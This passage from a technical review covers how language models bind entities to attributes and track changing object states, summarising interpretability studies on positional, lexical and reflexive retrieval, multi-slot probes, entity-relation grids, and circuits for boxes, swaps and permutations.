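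For a list of 20, this makes 44 adjustable numbers. To fit them, the researchers ran 150 interventions on each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R and averaged the probabilities that the language model gave to the 20 candidates. They used 70 per cent of these averages for fitting and split the rest between validation and testing. They measured fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B on the music task.

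| Version of the causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact place only, no spread | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
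| All candidates equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The "95% agreement" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report is this similarity score. It means the predicted probabilities are very close to the average ones, not that the causal model predicts 95% of individual answers correctly. The full version scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on another task and in Qwen2.5-7B.

The ablations are consistent with the patching results. Position contributes in every case, but removing the lexical term has little effect when the answer comes first in its group, and removing the reflexive term has little effect when the answer comes last.

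Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the earlier view, in which the model looks up an exact position, does worse than treating all candidates as equally likely. The comparison is a bit harsh, because the exact-position version puts all the probability on one item and so scores badly whenever the language model spreads its probability over several. When a bell curve spreads the probability around the position, position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84 in Gemma and 0.77 to 0.87 in Qwen. So a large part of the improvement comes from letting the position be approximate, and the rest from adding the other two mechanisms.

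A high score for a combined model also doesn't show that every mechanism in it matters. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) used the same approach to explain which pronoun a model chooses for a person. A mixture of binding, recency and stereotype reached similarities of 0.915 to 0.995, but recency and stereotype accounted for most of the fit, and removing the binding term sometimes made no difference or improved it. A model may make little use of binding when a text offers easier cues.

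### What short lists hide

A list of two groups has only two possible answers, so the three mechanisms can't each predict a different one. It also has no middle group, and a list of three has only one. An experiment on such short lists can therefore support an account based on order without revealing that it fails on longer ones.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The positional mechanism's influence on the middle groups fell as the lists grew. To control for text length, the researchers added filler to the shorter lists until all the texts were equally long. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. Linear probes showed a similar pattern. They easily distinguished the first and last groups from the others, but the vectors for the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists.

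These findings are compatible with the lookback account, because a position, a name or a pointer to an item can each serve as the mark that a lookback copies to two tokens. But the claim that this mark always encodes order doesn't generalise.

Averages can hide the same problem within a single list length. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the positional account on lists of ten groups. Gemma-2-2B answered questions about these lists with over 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers paired texts and patched each one's vector into the other. The positional account correctly predicted both answers in only 24 per cent of pairs.

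An algorithm then searched for a set of texts in which nearly every pair passed this test. It mostly selected texts with questions about the first three groups or the last one, and left out those about the six in between. For new texts chosen by this rule, position predicted 90 per cent of the patched answers. The positional account therefore explains some places in the list well and others poorly, which an overall score wouldn't show.

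Real texts also have other material between the facts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in Gemma-2-2B's box task. The mix of mechanisms stayed about the same across a tenfold increase in length, but with more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

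They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. But they chose filler with nothing to bind. An ordinary story has many more people and objects that could compete with the right answer, so these results may not apply to one. Changing the wording of the groups, for example to "is stored in" or "ended up in", made no difference.

### The mix depends on the architecture

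All nine models in these experiments use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every attention layer. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some newer models are hybrids that vary the position encoding from layer to layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test with 20 groups on 22 models, of which 13 use standard RoPE and nine are hybrids.

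The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in every standard model, while the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in every hybrid. The share of answers that followed position ranged from 17 per cent in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 46 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B. The gap between the top two mechanisms was sometimes tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, a standard model, 24.1 per cent of answers followed position and 23.1 per cent followed content.

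These models differ in many ways besides position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models trained in the same way. The first used RoPE and full attention throughout. In the second, half the layers could attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third was like the second, but had no position encoding in the layers that could attend to the whole text. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30 in the first model and 0.14 in the third. The short attention window alone did not lower the ratio.

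Probes suggest why. They identified an item's place in the list with 94.8 per cent accuracy in the first model but 82.7 per cent in the third, and the object paired with each box about 99 per cent of the time in both models.

Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a four-word key, and asked each model for one of them. When the keys shared two words, the model with RoPE throughout found the right number 84.6 per cent of the time and the third model only 57.4 per cent. But on a test that asks for several values at once, the third model scored 85.7 and the model with RoPE throughout scored 35.0. Relying on content seems to help a model gather everything relevant, but also to make it more likely to confuse similar items.

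### What the combined model leaves open

The formula adds the three signals, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw them affect each other. When the lexical mechanism selected a group near the one selected by position, the lexical signal got stronger and the positional one weaker. When it selected a group near the reflexive mechanism's choice, the lexical signal got weaker. The formula has no term for either effect. It also doesn't explain the values of the weights, which the researchers fitted separately for each type of question.

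It also doesn't identify the attention heads that do the retrieving. Lee and colleagues' nine-box experiments partly answer this for Llama 3.1-8B, where they found nine heads that often attend to the correct box. Swapping only the order coordinates or only the content coordinates still moved some of a head's attention to another box, so the same head can use both positional and lexical signals. In one example, a head's order signal gave some support to one wrong box, and its content signal gave some to another, which wouldn't be obvious from the attention pattern alone.

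Many answers also fit none of the mechanisms. The share of such answers ranged from 6.5 to 43.2 per cent across Enouen and Galhotra's 22 models. Some are probably near misses by the positional mechanism, but the analysis doesn't separate them from other errors. The share was close to half in two further models that have recurrent layers in place of many attention layers, so these models may retrieve items in some other way.

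The formula describes answers after an intervention, so it should also help to explain the mistakes that models make on their own. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) examined such mistakes in seven models. An item's position in the text helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, with scores from 0.593 to 0.843, where 0.5 is chance. But models were more accurate on early items, and accuracy didn't recover at the end of the list. Wrong answers also came from neighbouring positions no more often than chance, whereas neighbours should be the most likely mistakes if a model tracks position imprecisely.

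## Several entities on one token, and tables of entities and relations

A single tag per pair links the vector at "London" to one person and the vector at "Paris" to another, but this isn't enough for some texts. To notice that Bob's character clashes with that of the person described before him, a model has to combine information about two people, perhaps in one vector. If Jose comes from Austin but lives in Berlin, a tag that means only "second person" fits both cities. Two studies from April 2026 examined these cases.

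### A probe with several slots

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether the tokens that describe one character also carry information about earlier characters. They prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters. Each description has four sentences that imply one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "organized". They ran Qwen3-32B on these prompts and saved the residual stream from layer 45 of 64 at each sentence's full stop.

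An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights for "brave". It would work badly if the model used one direction for "this character is brave" and another for "the previous character is brave". Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe therefore has K linear classifiers, which all the characters share, and a separate router for each character. For an activation h and a character e, it computes

αₑ = softmax(Rₑᵀh),  zₖ = Wₖᵀh,  pₑ = softmax(Σₖ αₑₖ zₖ)

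Here zₖ contains classifier k's scores for the 15 traits, αₑ contains the weights that character e's router gives the classifiers, and pₑ is the resulting prediction of that character's trait. At a full stop in Bob's description, Alice's router can select one classifier and Bob's router another. The researchers supplied the traits but didn't specify what each classifier should do. They call each classifier that specialises during training a slot.

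With one slot, the probe was right 29.7 per cent of the time on new prompts. A second slot raised this to 47.0 per cent, a third to 54.2 and a fourth to 56.3, and more slots made little difference. The figures include characters from much earlier in the list, which lowers them. A probe that was always right about the current character and at chance on the rest would score about 27 per cent, and one that was also always right about the previous character would score about 46. The first two slots roughly match these two cases, with one predicting the trait of the character being described (the current-entity slot) and the other predicting the trait of the character just before (the prior-entity slot). Traits from further back are harder to decode, except for the first character's, which can still be decoded deep into the list.

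Adding a second slot helped about as much in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and slightly less in Qwen3-0.6B. The same two slots appeared when the user and the model took turns describing characters, whichever of them was speaking. In these conversations, Qwen3-32B also had a slot for earlier characters described by the same speaker, but extra slots like this varied between models.

### Why the second slot doesn't look like a rotated copy

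The weights of the two slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots read from largely different directions. This result alone would be consistent with additive matrix binding with a random rotation.

But a rotation preserves angles, so if one slot's weights were a rotated copy of the other's, "brave" and "ambitious" would be equally similar in both slots. Bogdan and Lindsey calculated the similarity of every pair of traits within each slot, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.34, whereas a rotated copy would give 1, apart from noise.

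This is evidence against a single rotation, but not against additive matrix binding in general, because a matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others also changes angles. The figure also describes the probe's weights, which may not match the model's own directions, because a classifier's weights depend partly on what other variation it has to ignore. Errors in estimating the weights would lower the correlation further.

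A related case does look like a rotated copy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In dialogues, the model had one set of directions for the present speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's, but the similarities among the emotions were highly consistent between the two sets. They derived their directions from average activations rather than trained classifiers, which might explain some of the difference. Bogdan and Lindsey also computed such averages for a later experiment, and comparing them across the two slots would be a useful check.

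### What the model uses each slot for

To test whether the model uses the second slot, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Each test had 200 trials with six characters per list.

In the first test, the question is who came after Alice. The answer is Bob in the original list and David in a second version, where Alice and Carol have swapped places. The researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. Those sentences have the same words in the same places in both versions, so the patch changes only the information their tokens carry about other characters. The patch shifted the model's preference from Bob towards David. Patching the keys had more effect than patching the values, which suggests that an attention head attends to a token marked "the previous character is Alice" and then copies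 the name there.

The question in the second test is whether any neighbours have opposite traits. The researchers added a direction for "the previous character is uncool" at "cool" and subtracted the one for Alice's real trait. They didn't use patching, because an activation from a text with a real conflict might already contain the conclusion that the two traits clash. The added direction made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. These changes worked only when applied to the input to the MLPs, not to the keys and values. The MLPs at Bob's tokens therefore seem to combine the two slots and compute whether the traits conflict.

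Direct questions gave a different result:

| Question | Patching the character's own tokens | Patching the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Shifts the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Shifts the answer to "yes" | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Shifts the answer | No effect |

A probe can read Alice's height from Bob's tokens, but the model doesn't seem to use that copy to answer the last two questions. The result for "Is anyone tall?" is especially informative because none of the characters in the original list was tall. If the model searched the prior-entity slot, a single "tall" there should have been enough for a "yes", but changing the slot had no effect. It also had no effect when the model had to recite the list.

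The model usually doesn't need the second copy because attention can go straight to Alice's own tokens. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that models similarly depend on a name's own tokens when they have to repeat it. When attention from the output position to those tokens was blocked, the surrounding words generally didn't hold the information needed to recover the name. A short description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", could hold that information, but only if the description was true.

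### Two facts that share a word

Some sentences make it harder for a model to keep one fact per token. Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". When the model reads "Alice prepares", the object hasn't appeared yet, and when it reads "food", that token belongs to two facts: Alice prepares food, and Bob consumes it.

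The test used 100 such texts with four questions each. Guessing between the two objects would score 50 per cent. A model that stored only one of the two facts at each object would answer half the questions correctly and guess the rest, scoring 75 per cent, so that score isn't evidence that a model stored both facts.

Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent mistakes, as did GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

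Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at each name. This supports the idea that storing two facts on one token causes the difficulty. However, the original construction is rarer in ordinary writing than either alternative, so some of the errors could come from models having seen it less often in training.

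Nobody has looked inside the models that passed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models might:

- form a combined feature such as "Alice prepares" and store two of these at "food";
- keep each person and verb together in a separate slot at "food";
- avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop.

A model that reasons in writing before it answers could also restate the facts in separate sentences, but the tests required an immediate answer.

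### A grid of entities and relations

The other study deals with several facts about the same entity. Dai and colleagues found a single order direction in 2024. Their 2026 paper proposes replacing it with a Cell-based Binding Representation, in which an attribute's tag has two coordinates, one for the entity it belongs to and one for the relation that connects them. If Jose is the second person in a story and "lives in" is the second relation, then "Berlin", where Jose lives, is in cell (2, 2).

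Dai and colleagues tested Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on texts from five domains: cities, jobs, family and work relationships, people's possessions, and the countries where products are made, designed, exported or banned. Each text describes three entities through four relations, giving a 3 × 4 grid of 12 attributes. To make the texts less repetitive, they used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite them as short stories, 1,000 per domain.

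The researchers took the activation at each attribute, labelled it with its two numbers, and applied partial least squares, which finds the directions along which the activations and labels vary together most strongly. Principal component analysis, which they had used for the order direction, ignores the labels. Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers, from about 10 to 20. When they plotted the activations along the first two directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

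To test whether the model uses the grid, the paper uses questions of the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" In the story, Sean lives in Perm, so the right answer is the city where Jose lives. The question doesn't name the relation, so the model can't find the answer by matching words like "living in".

Dai and colleagues sampled 10,000 points across the grid. They moved the activation at an attribute such as "Berlin" towards each point and recorded how highly the model scored "Berlin" as the answer. The score was highest in that attribute's own cell and fell off smoothly outside it. In some domains a few cells were missing from the map, apparently because two dimensions weren't enough to separate them.

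Other experiments changed the question but not the story. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" by one step made the model favour the attribute that Jose has under the next relation, such as the city he loves. Shifting the entity number at "Jose" made it favour the next person's city. Both shifts also worked at the last token, where the model seems to combine the two numbers before it searches the story. In all five domains and both models, the shifts made the model favour the expected answer more and the original answer less, although the researchers tuned the strength of the shifts. They also identified a small group of attention heads, mainly in the middle layers, that carry this information to the last token. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy far more than disabling random ones.

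### What the two coordinates encode

The numbers might only reflect where an attribute occurs in the text. Dai and colleagues tested this by shuffling the second and third entities' attributes, while the first entity still introduced the relations in the usual order. Directions fitted to the original stories predicted the numbers in the shuffled ones, and vice versa, with an R² of around 0.8 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The relation number therefore depends mostly on the relation rather than the attribute's position. The fit is worse than on unshuffled stories, though, so position may have some influence.

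In another set of stories, the text describes where a window, a glass and a keyboard come from and then returns to the window, so an attribute late in the text can belong to the first entity. The earlier work on order tags did not include texts of this kind. The entity number was still easy to predict, which suggests that an entity gets its number when it first appears and keeps it. But the researchers report only decoding for these stories, so we don't know whether the model's answers depend on the number in the same way.

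The grid was also present in 13 arrangements where some entities lacked some relations, with an R² of about 0.95. In the simplest of these, each relation occurred only once, so the relation number alone was enough to identify the attribute.

The second coordinate partly reflects the meaning of the relation it marks, whereas a binding ID has no content of its own. When two relations had similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", their attributes were also close together in the grid.

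It's less clear how far the grid is shared between domains. Directions fitted to one domain often predicted the numbers poorly in another. Dai and colleagues improved the predictions by first adding a translation vector, the average difference between the two domains' activations for the same cell. But choosing the vector requires knowing the cell in advance, so the vector itself can supply the answer. Even if the second domain's activations contained no information about cells, adding the right vector for each cell would move them to that cell's average position in the first domain, and the prediction would succeed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may contain some information about the cell, since in some cases the vector alone did better than the original activation. A fairer test would use one vector for all the cells.

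They tested the entity coordinate by using it to recover facts that contradict a stereotype, such as that the CEO in a text is a woman. In Tulu-2-13B, it identified the right person in 94 per cent of these cases and 95 per cent of stereotypical ones. An earlier method for finding bound tokens scored about 83 and 93 per cent, by their reading of its published charts. When asked directly, the model was right in about 56 and 100 per cent of cases, so its activations contained pairings that its answers often didn't reflect.

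Each controlled story had only three entities. In a text with 20 people, the entity coordinate may be less precise for those in the middle, as the order signal was in the long lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested. On Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with labelled relations, the coordinates were easier to recover from passages that resembled the training examples.

Even a complete grid has only one cell for each pair of entity and relation, which isn't enough if a flower is red in reality but purple in a painting. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied this case in three small language models. They found a few directions that determine which version the model reports. Directions trained to switch between reality and one kind of context, such as a belief, also worked for other kinds, such as a film or the past, and did much better than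 random directions. These directions would amount to a third coordinate, for the context in which a fact holds.

### Compared with a single tag

The two April studies both extend the single tag. One adds a prior-entity slot, which puts a second description on a token so that later layers can compare neighbouring entities. The other uses a grid, which keeps one tag per attribute but gives each tag a second coordinate, so that one entity can have several attributes.

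The grid doesn't solve the problem of a word shared by two entities. If Alice is 1 and Bob is 2, and "prepares" is 1 and "consumes" is 2, then "food" belongs in cells (1, 1) and (2, 2), and "drinks" in (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the model added the coordinates, both words would get (3, 3), and it couldn't tell who prepares what. The red square and blue circle pose the same problem. This ambiguity would explain scores near chance, though neither study tested whether models add tags in this way. Separate slots for the two facts would avoid it, but the prior-entity slot didn't provide such pairings in Bogdan and Lindsey's tests.

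A method that labels one direction at a time might find parts of both structures but would probably misdescribe them. For example, an SAE could learn a direction for "the previous character is tall". As Bogdan and Lindsey point out, automatic labelling usually looks at the words around the tokens where a direction is most active. Here those words would describe Bob, who is cool, so the label would be wrong. Someone who suspected an echo feature could look for its counterpart in the current-entity slot, but no single rotation would match all the pairs if the slots aren't rotated copies.

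The grid is difficult for a different reason, because its directions work as scales. The inputs with the highest values on the entity direction would all concern the last entity, so a label based on them, such as "last person mentioned", would miss that intermediate values stand for the people in between. An SAE might divide the grid into 12 features, one per cell. Each could get an accurate label, such as "where the second person lives", but the labels wouldn't show that the features share two coordinates, or that the model can combine an entity number from one word with a relation number from another.

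Both studies found these structures by searching for features chosen in advance, which were the traits of particular characters in one study and the entity and relation numbers in the other. Even a correct label for the prior-entity slot would not have made its function clear. A researcher who found a direction for "the previous character is tall" would reasonably expect the model to use it when asked whether anyone is tall, and only the patching experiments showed that it doesn't.

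## Following objects through changes of state

Most experiments on binding use texts whose facts never change. Tracking is harder. Suppose a text reads: "The apple is in Box A. Move the apple from Box A to Box B. Empty Box B." A model could keep a record of both boxes and update it after every sentence:

| After the sentence | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| The apple is in Box A. | apple | nothing |
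| Move the apple from Box A to Box B. | nothing | apple |
| Empty Box B. | nothing | nothing |

The model could then answer any question from the last row. Alternatively, it could collect the relevant sentences only after it receives the question. If the question is what Box B contains, the relevant sentences are the two that mention Box B, and the second cancels the first.

Collecting sentences on demand can go wrong in two ways. The model can lose track of their order, which matters because Box B would still contain the apple if it had been emptied before the apple was moved there. The model can also miss a relevant sentence that shares no words with the question. "Empty Box B" doesn't mention the apple, so the model must first work out that the apple was in Box B before it can say where the apple is now.

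Updating a record is difficult for a transformer too. The model has to store each new version of the record in the vectors at later tokens, and a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed at other positions. If the model derives each row of the table from the row before, every change takes at least one more layer, and a long enough text will have more changes than the model has layers.

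### States that a probe can decode

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) examines whether the language models BART and T5 represent the changing states of objects. One of its datasets, Alchemy, describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers first trained the models to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to decode each beaker's final contents from the vectors at its initial description.

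Those vectors can reflect later instructions because the encoders in BART and T5 let tokens attend in both directions. In an autoregressive model, a token's vector cannot depend on later text, so the same probe could not recover the effects of those instructions from it.

The T5 probe correctly identified the state of 75.5 per cent of beakers, compared with 64.9 per cent for a probe on an untrained network and 62.7 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed. Even if the T5 probe made no mistakes on the unchanged beakers, it must have been correct for at least about a third of those that changed. But it got every beaker in a text right only 14.3 per cent of the time. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) cites a later analysis by Kim and Schuster, who found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

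Li, Nye and Andreas also tested whether the models use these vectors. They took two texts that began with the same beakers. The first text ended by draining the first beaker, and the second ended by draining the second. They then copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first, so that both beakers should be empty, a situation neither text had described. T5's next instruction fitted this situation 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unmixed texts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the representation as approximate, since many instructions still didn't fit. The experiment replaced whole vectors, so it shows that the model uses something stored at those words, but not that it uses the directions the probe found.

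The small GPT trained on Othello moves avoids the problem of trivial cases. Its input lists only the squares played, and a move can flip discs on other squares, so a probe can't recover the board by copying from the input. But even decoding the board perfectly wouldn't show how the model computed it. The model might compute the board after move 30 from the board after move 29, or directly from the 30 moves. To tell which, researchers have to find out whether the intermediate states appear and, if so, where and in which layers.

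### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed a test in 2023 that distinguishes tracking from copying. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, the text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives between one and twelve operations that change them. The model has to state what each box contains at the end. The researchers group the scores by how many operations affected each box, because a model can answer correctly for an unchanged box by copying the initial description.

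Kim and Schuster found robust tracking only in large models trained on a lot of code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* argues that tasks like theirs are closer to solving a puzzle or running a program than to understanding a story. Using more natural narratives, it found tracking in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the larger models were more accurate than people. Both people and models did worse as the situations became more complex.

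The first detailed account of a circuit for this task left out the operations. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B texts like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, followed by "Box F contains the". They used path patching, which replaces what one attention head passes to another and leaves the head's other effects alone. They found 72 heads that work in four steps:

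1. At the first "F", heads collect information about the phrase it belongs to.
2. At the second "F", heads attend to the first one and pick up the position of the apple.
3. At the last token, heads copy this position from the second "F".
4. Further heads at the last token use the position to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

This is a lookback that uses position as its marker. The 72 heads alone answered 66 per cent of the questions correctly, the same share as the whole model and well above the 14 per cent expected by chance.

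Two versions of the model with extra training in arithmetic reached 82 per cent, and the same 72 heads accounted for 72 or 73 of those points. Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of the heads in step 4 from an arithmetic-trained model into the original one, and the original reached the same accuracy. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, because the original model probably couldn't have used the outputs of a new circuit with its own code. But the contents of the boxes never changed, so the circuit explains binding and not tracking.

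### Looking for the stored record

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reintroduced the operations in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Their texts include sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1", "Remove the jar from Box 2" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and end with "Box 1 contains the". They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a model with extra training on code, and checked many results in Llama-3.1-70B.

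If a model keeps a record of all the boxes, a probe should be able to recover every object's location from it. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict which box, if any, each of 100 objects was in, and another set to predict only whether each object was in the queried box. Both sets used the vector at the last token. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set was right less than 30 per cent of the time in CodeLlama (chance is about 12 per cent), and the second was right nearly 90 per cent of the time (chance is about 50 per cent). Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar. The vector therefore contains much more information about the queried box than about the others.

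The last token may be the wrong place to look, since the model has already processed the question by then. The researchers also tried the full stop after the last operation, but decoding was worse there. The record may instead be spread out, with each box's current contents stored where the text last mentions that box. In CodeLlama, a probe for this found only 29 per cent of the objects that were present, and only 13 per cent of the objects it reported were really there. But the researchers probed only the final layer, which may be too late, because some information about the operations was easiest to decode in layers 5 to 10.

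Tang and colleagues found that the box's earlier and final contents were decodable in roughly the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel. If the model went through the changes one by one, layer by layer, after reading the question, the earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones.

How far this generalises is uncertain, because the models weren't very good at the task in this form. CodeLlama named the exact contents of a box in at most 23 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at most 56 per cent. With two solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91 per cent for boxes with one relevant operation and 57 per cent for boxes with seven. The layer analysis used only texts that the model had answered correctly, but a model that tracks objects well might still track them in a different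 way.

### Putting in and taking out

The mechanism for adding an object is much like the one for the initial description. Tang and colleagues found a circuit for "Put the watch into Box 1" with the same four steps as before. The first two steps mostly used different heads, but both circuits passed on the object's position through the same few directions. CodeLlama struggled to combine a box's original and added contents, usually naming one or the other and rarely both.

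Removal is harder to study because success means a word doesn't appear. The researchers measured how adding a removal sentence changed each object's score as the next word. As expected, "Remove the apple from Box 0" made "apple" less likely relative to other objects when the question was about Box 0. But a removal from another box also had a weaker version of this effect.

To find the cause, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each object as present in a given box, removed from it or never there. In a removal sentence, the probes could detect that the object was gone from either the object's token or the box's token. The researchers then erased this information from one token at a time. Erasing it at the object's token brought the object back into the answer. Erasing it at the box's token had no effect, so the model wasn't using the accurate information the probe had found there.

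The model thus seems to tag the jar as removed without recording that it was removed from Box 2. In the original task, each object occurs in only one box, so this shortcut always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
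|---|---|---|---|
| The removal names the wrong box | Box 3 holds a hat. Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains the… | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. Box 3 contains the… | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. Box 0 contains the… | 62% | 1% |

The second situation is the clearest test, because in the first a reader might reasonably assume that the writer got the box number wrong and wanted the hat gone. Erasing the tag in CodeLlama restored the missing object in 66 and 73 per cent of the failures in the first two situations, so the tag seems to cause most of them. It worked in only 24 per cent of the failures in the third, where the model also has to take the order of the sentences into account. The larger model almost never failed in the third situation,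 which a permanent tag on "peach" can't explain by itself. That model must have some way for the later sentence to override the earlier one.

The account of moves has a similar gap. According to Tang and colleagues, "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" makes the model tag the apple as removed and also mark it as present at "Box 1". If the removal tag suppresses the apple everywhere, it should also suppress it in Box 1, and nobody has shown how the second mark overrides the first. The removal tag also wouldn't handle "Empty Box B", which doesn't name an object to tag, and these experiments included no operations of that kind.

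### A circuit for swaps

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg studied sentences that change the contents of boxes without naming the items moved. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Next comes the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R," followed by a question about what Box R contains.

Oh and Demberg propose that the model keeps the original binding IDs and redirects its search when it answers. Suppose Box R has ID 0 and Box S, which holds a sock, has ID 1. If the boxes swap contents, a question about R leads to ID 0, the swap changes this to ID 1, and the model retrieves the sock, which had ID 1 from the start. A model that updated its record would instead bind the sock to Box R as soon as it read about the swap.

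They first traced the information in Gemma-9B by patching whole vectors. The identity of the sock went straight from its first mention to the end of the prompt, bypassing the boxes' labels, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. They also compared patching the full stop after the swap with patching the final colon, where the answer begins. If the full stop held a complete new record, patching it should have changed the answers for all the boxes. That patch had a limited effect on one box, while patching the colon affected all of them more strongly and consistently.

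Path patching then identified a small set of heads that account for most of the behaviour. The middle columns show how often the correct object scored highest.

| Model | Full model | Circuit alone | Heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 38 of 672 |
| Gemma-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 40 of 1,024 |

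Random sets of heads of the same size scored between 0.34 and 0.38, which is close to guessing among three objects.

One group of attention heads in the circuit appears to work as a pointer. In Gemma-9B, Oh and Demberg replaced only these heads' attention pattern with the pattern from another text, in which the answer was in a different place. This raised the score of the object at that place in the original text by 6.79. When the other text had different objects but the answer was in the same place, the score of the other text's object rose by only 0.26. The heads' attention therefore determines which place in the text the model reads from and doesn't carry the answer itself.

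The evidence that these heads compare binding IDs comes mostly from Gemma-9B, where shifting the query to another ID redirected their attention and shifting the keys as well cancelled the effect. In Gemma-12B, shifting the query moved the heads' strongest attention to the other ID in only 4 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when the shift was in a random direction. In the two Llama models, shifting both the query and the keys still redirected attention, which shouldn't happen if the heads match the query's ID against the keys' IDs. The four models seem to share the circuit, but its heads may find the right object in different ways.

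### Whether the two accounts conflict

Oh and Demberg's circuit carries an updated binding, but the model completes the update when it retrieves the answer, and the objects keep their original IDs. This differs from the stored record that Tang and colleagues looked for and did not find, and Oh and Demberg consider the two results consistent.

The accounts differ more in what the model does after the question. Tang and colleagues describe parallel collection, while the swap circuit works in a fixed order, from the box in the question to the box it was swapped with and then to the object. These descriptions are compatible because the circuit's steps follow references within one change, not a series of states. The sentences also call for different methods, since a removal names its object, which the model can then tag, while a swap names only boxes.

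Neither study settles what happens when several changes build on one another. Suppose the text first swaps the contents of Boxes R and S, then those of S and T. Box T ends up with the rabbit, but if the sentences come in the opposite order, it ends up with the sock. A model that uses both sentences but ignores their order can't get both cases right. Oh and Demberg got similar results with five boxes and an additional swap, but the extra swap was a distractor. They leave sequences of swaps to future work.

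### Combining changes before applying them

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) study such sequences in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations, each rearranging three or five objects. After every permutation, the model had to output the current order. The task is more general than it looks because many other tracking problems, such as simulating a simple machine with a fixed number of states, can be translated into permutations of five objects.

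Updating the order one permutation at a time would take about 100 layers. But a model can also combine neighbouring permutations before it knows what they apply to. This works because permutations are associative:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

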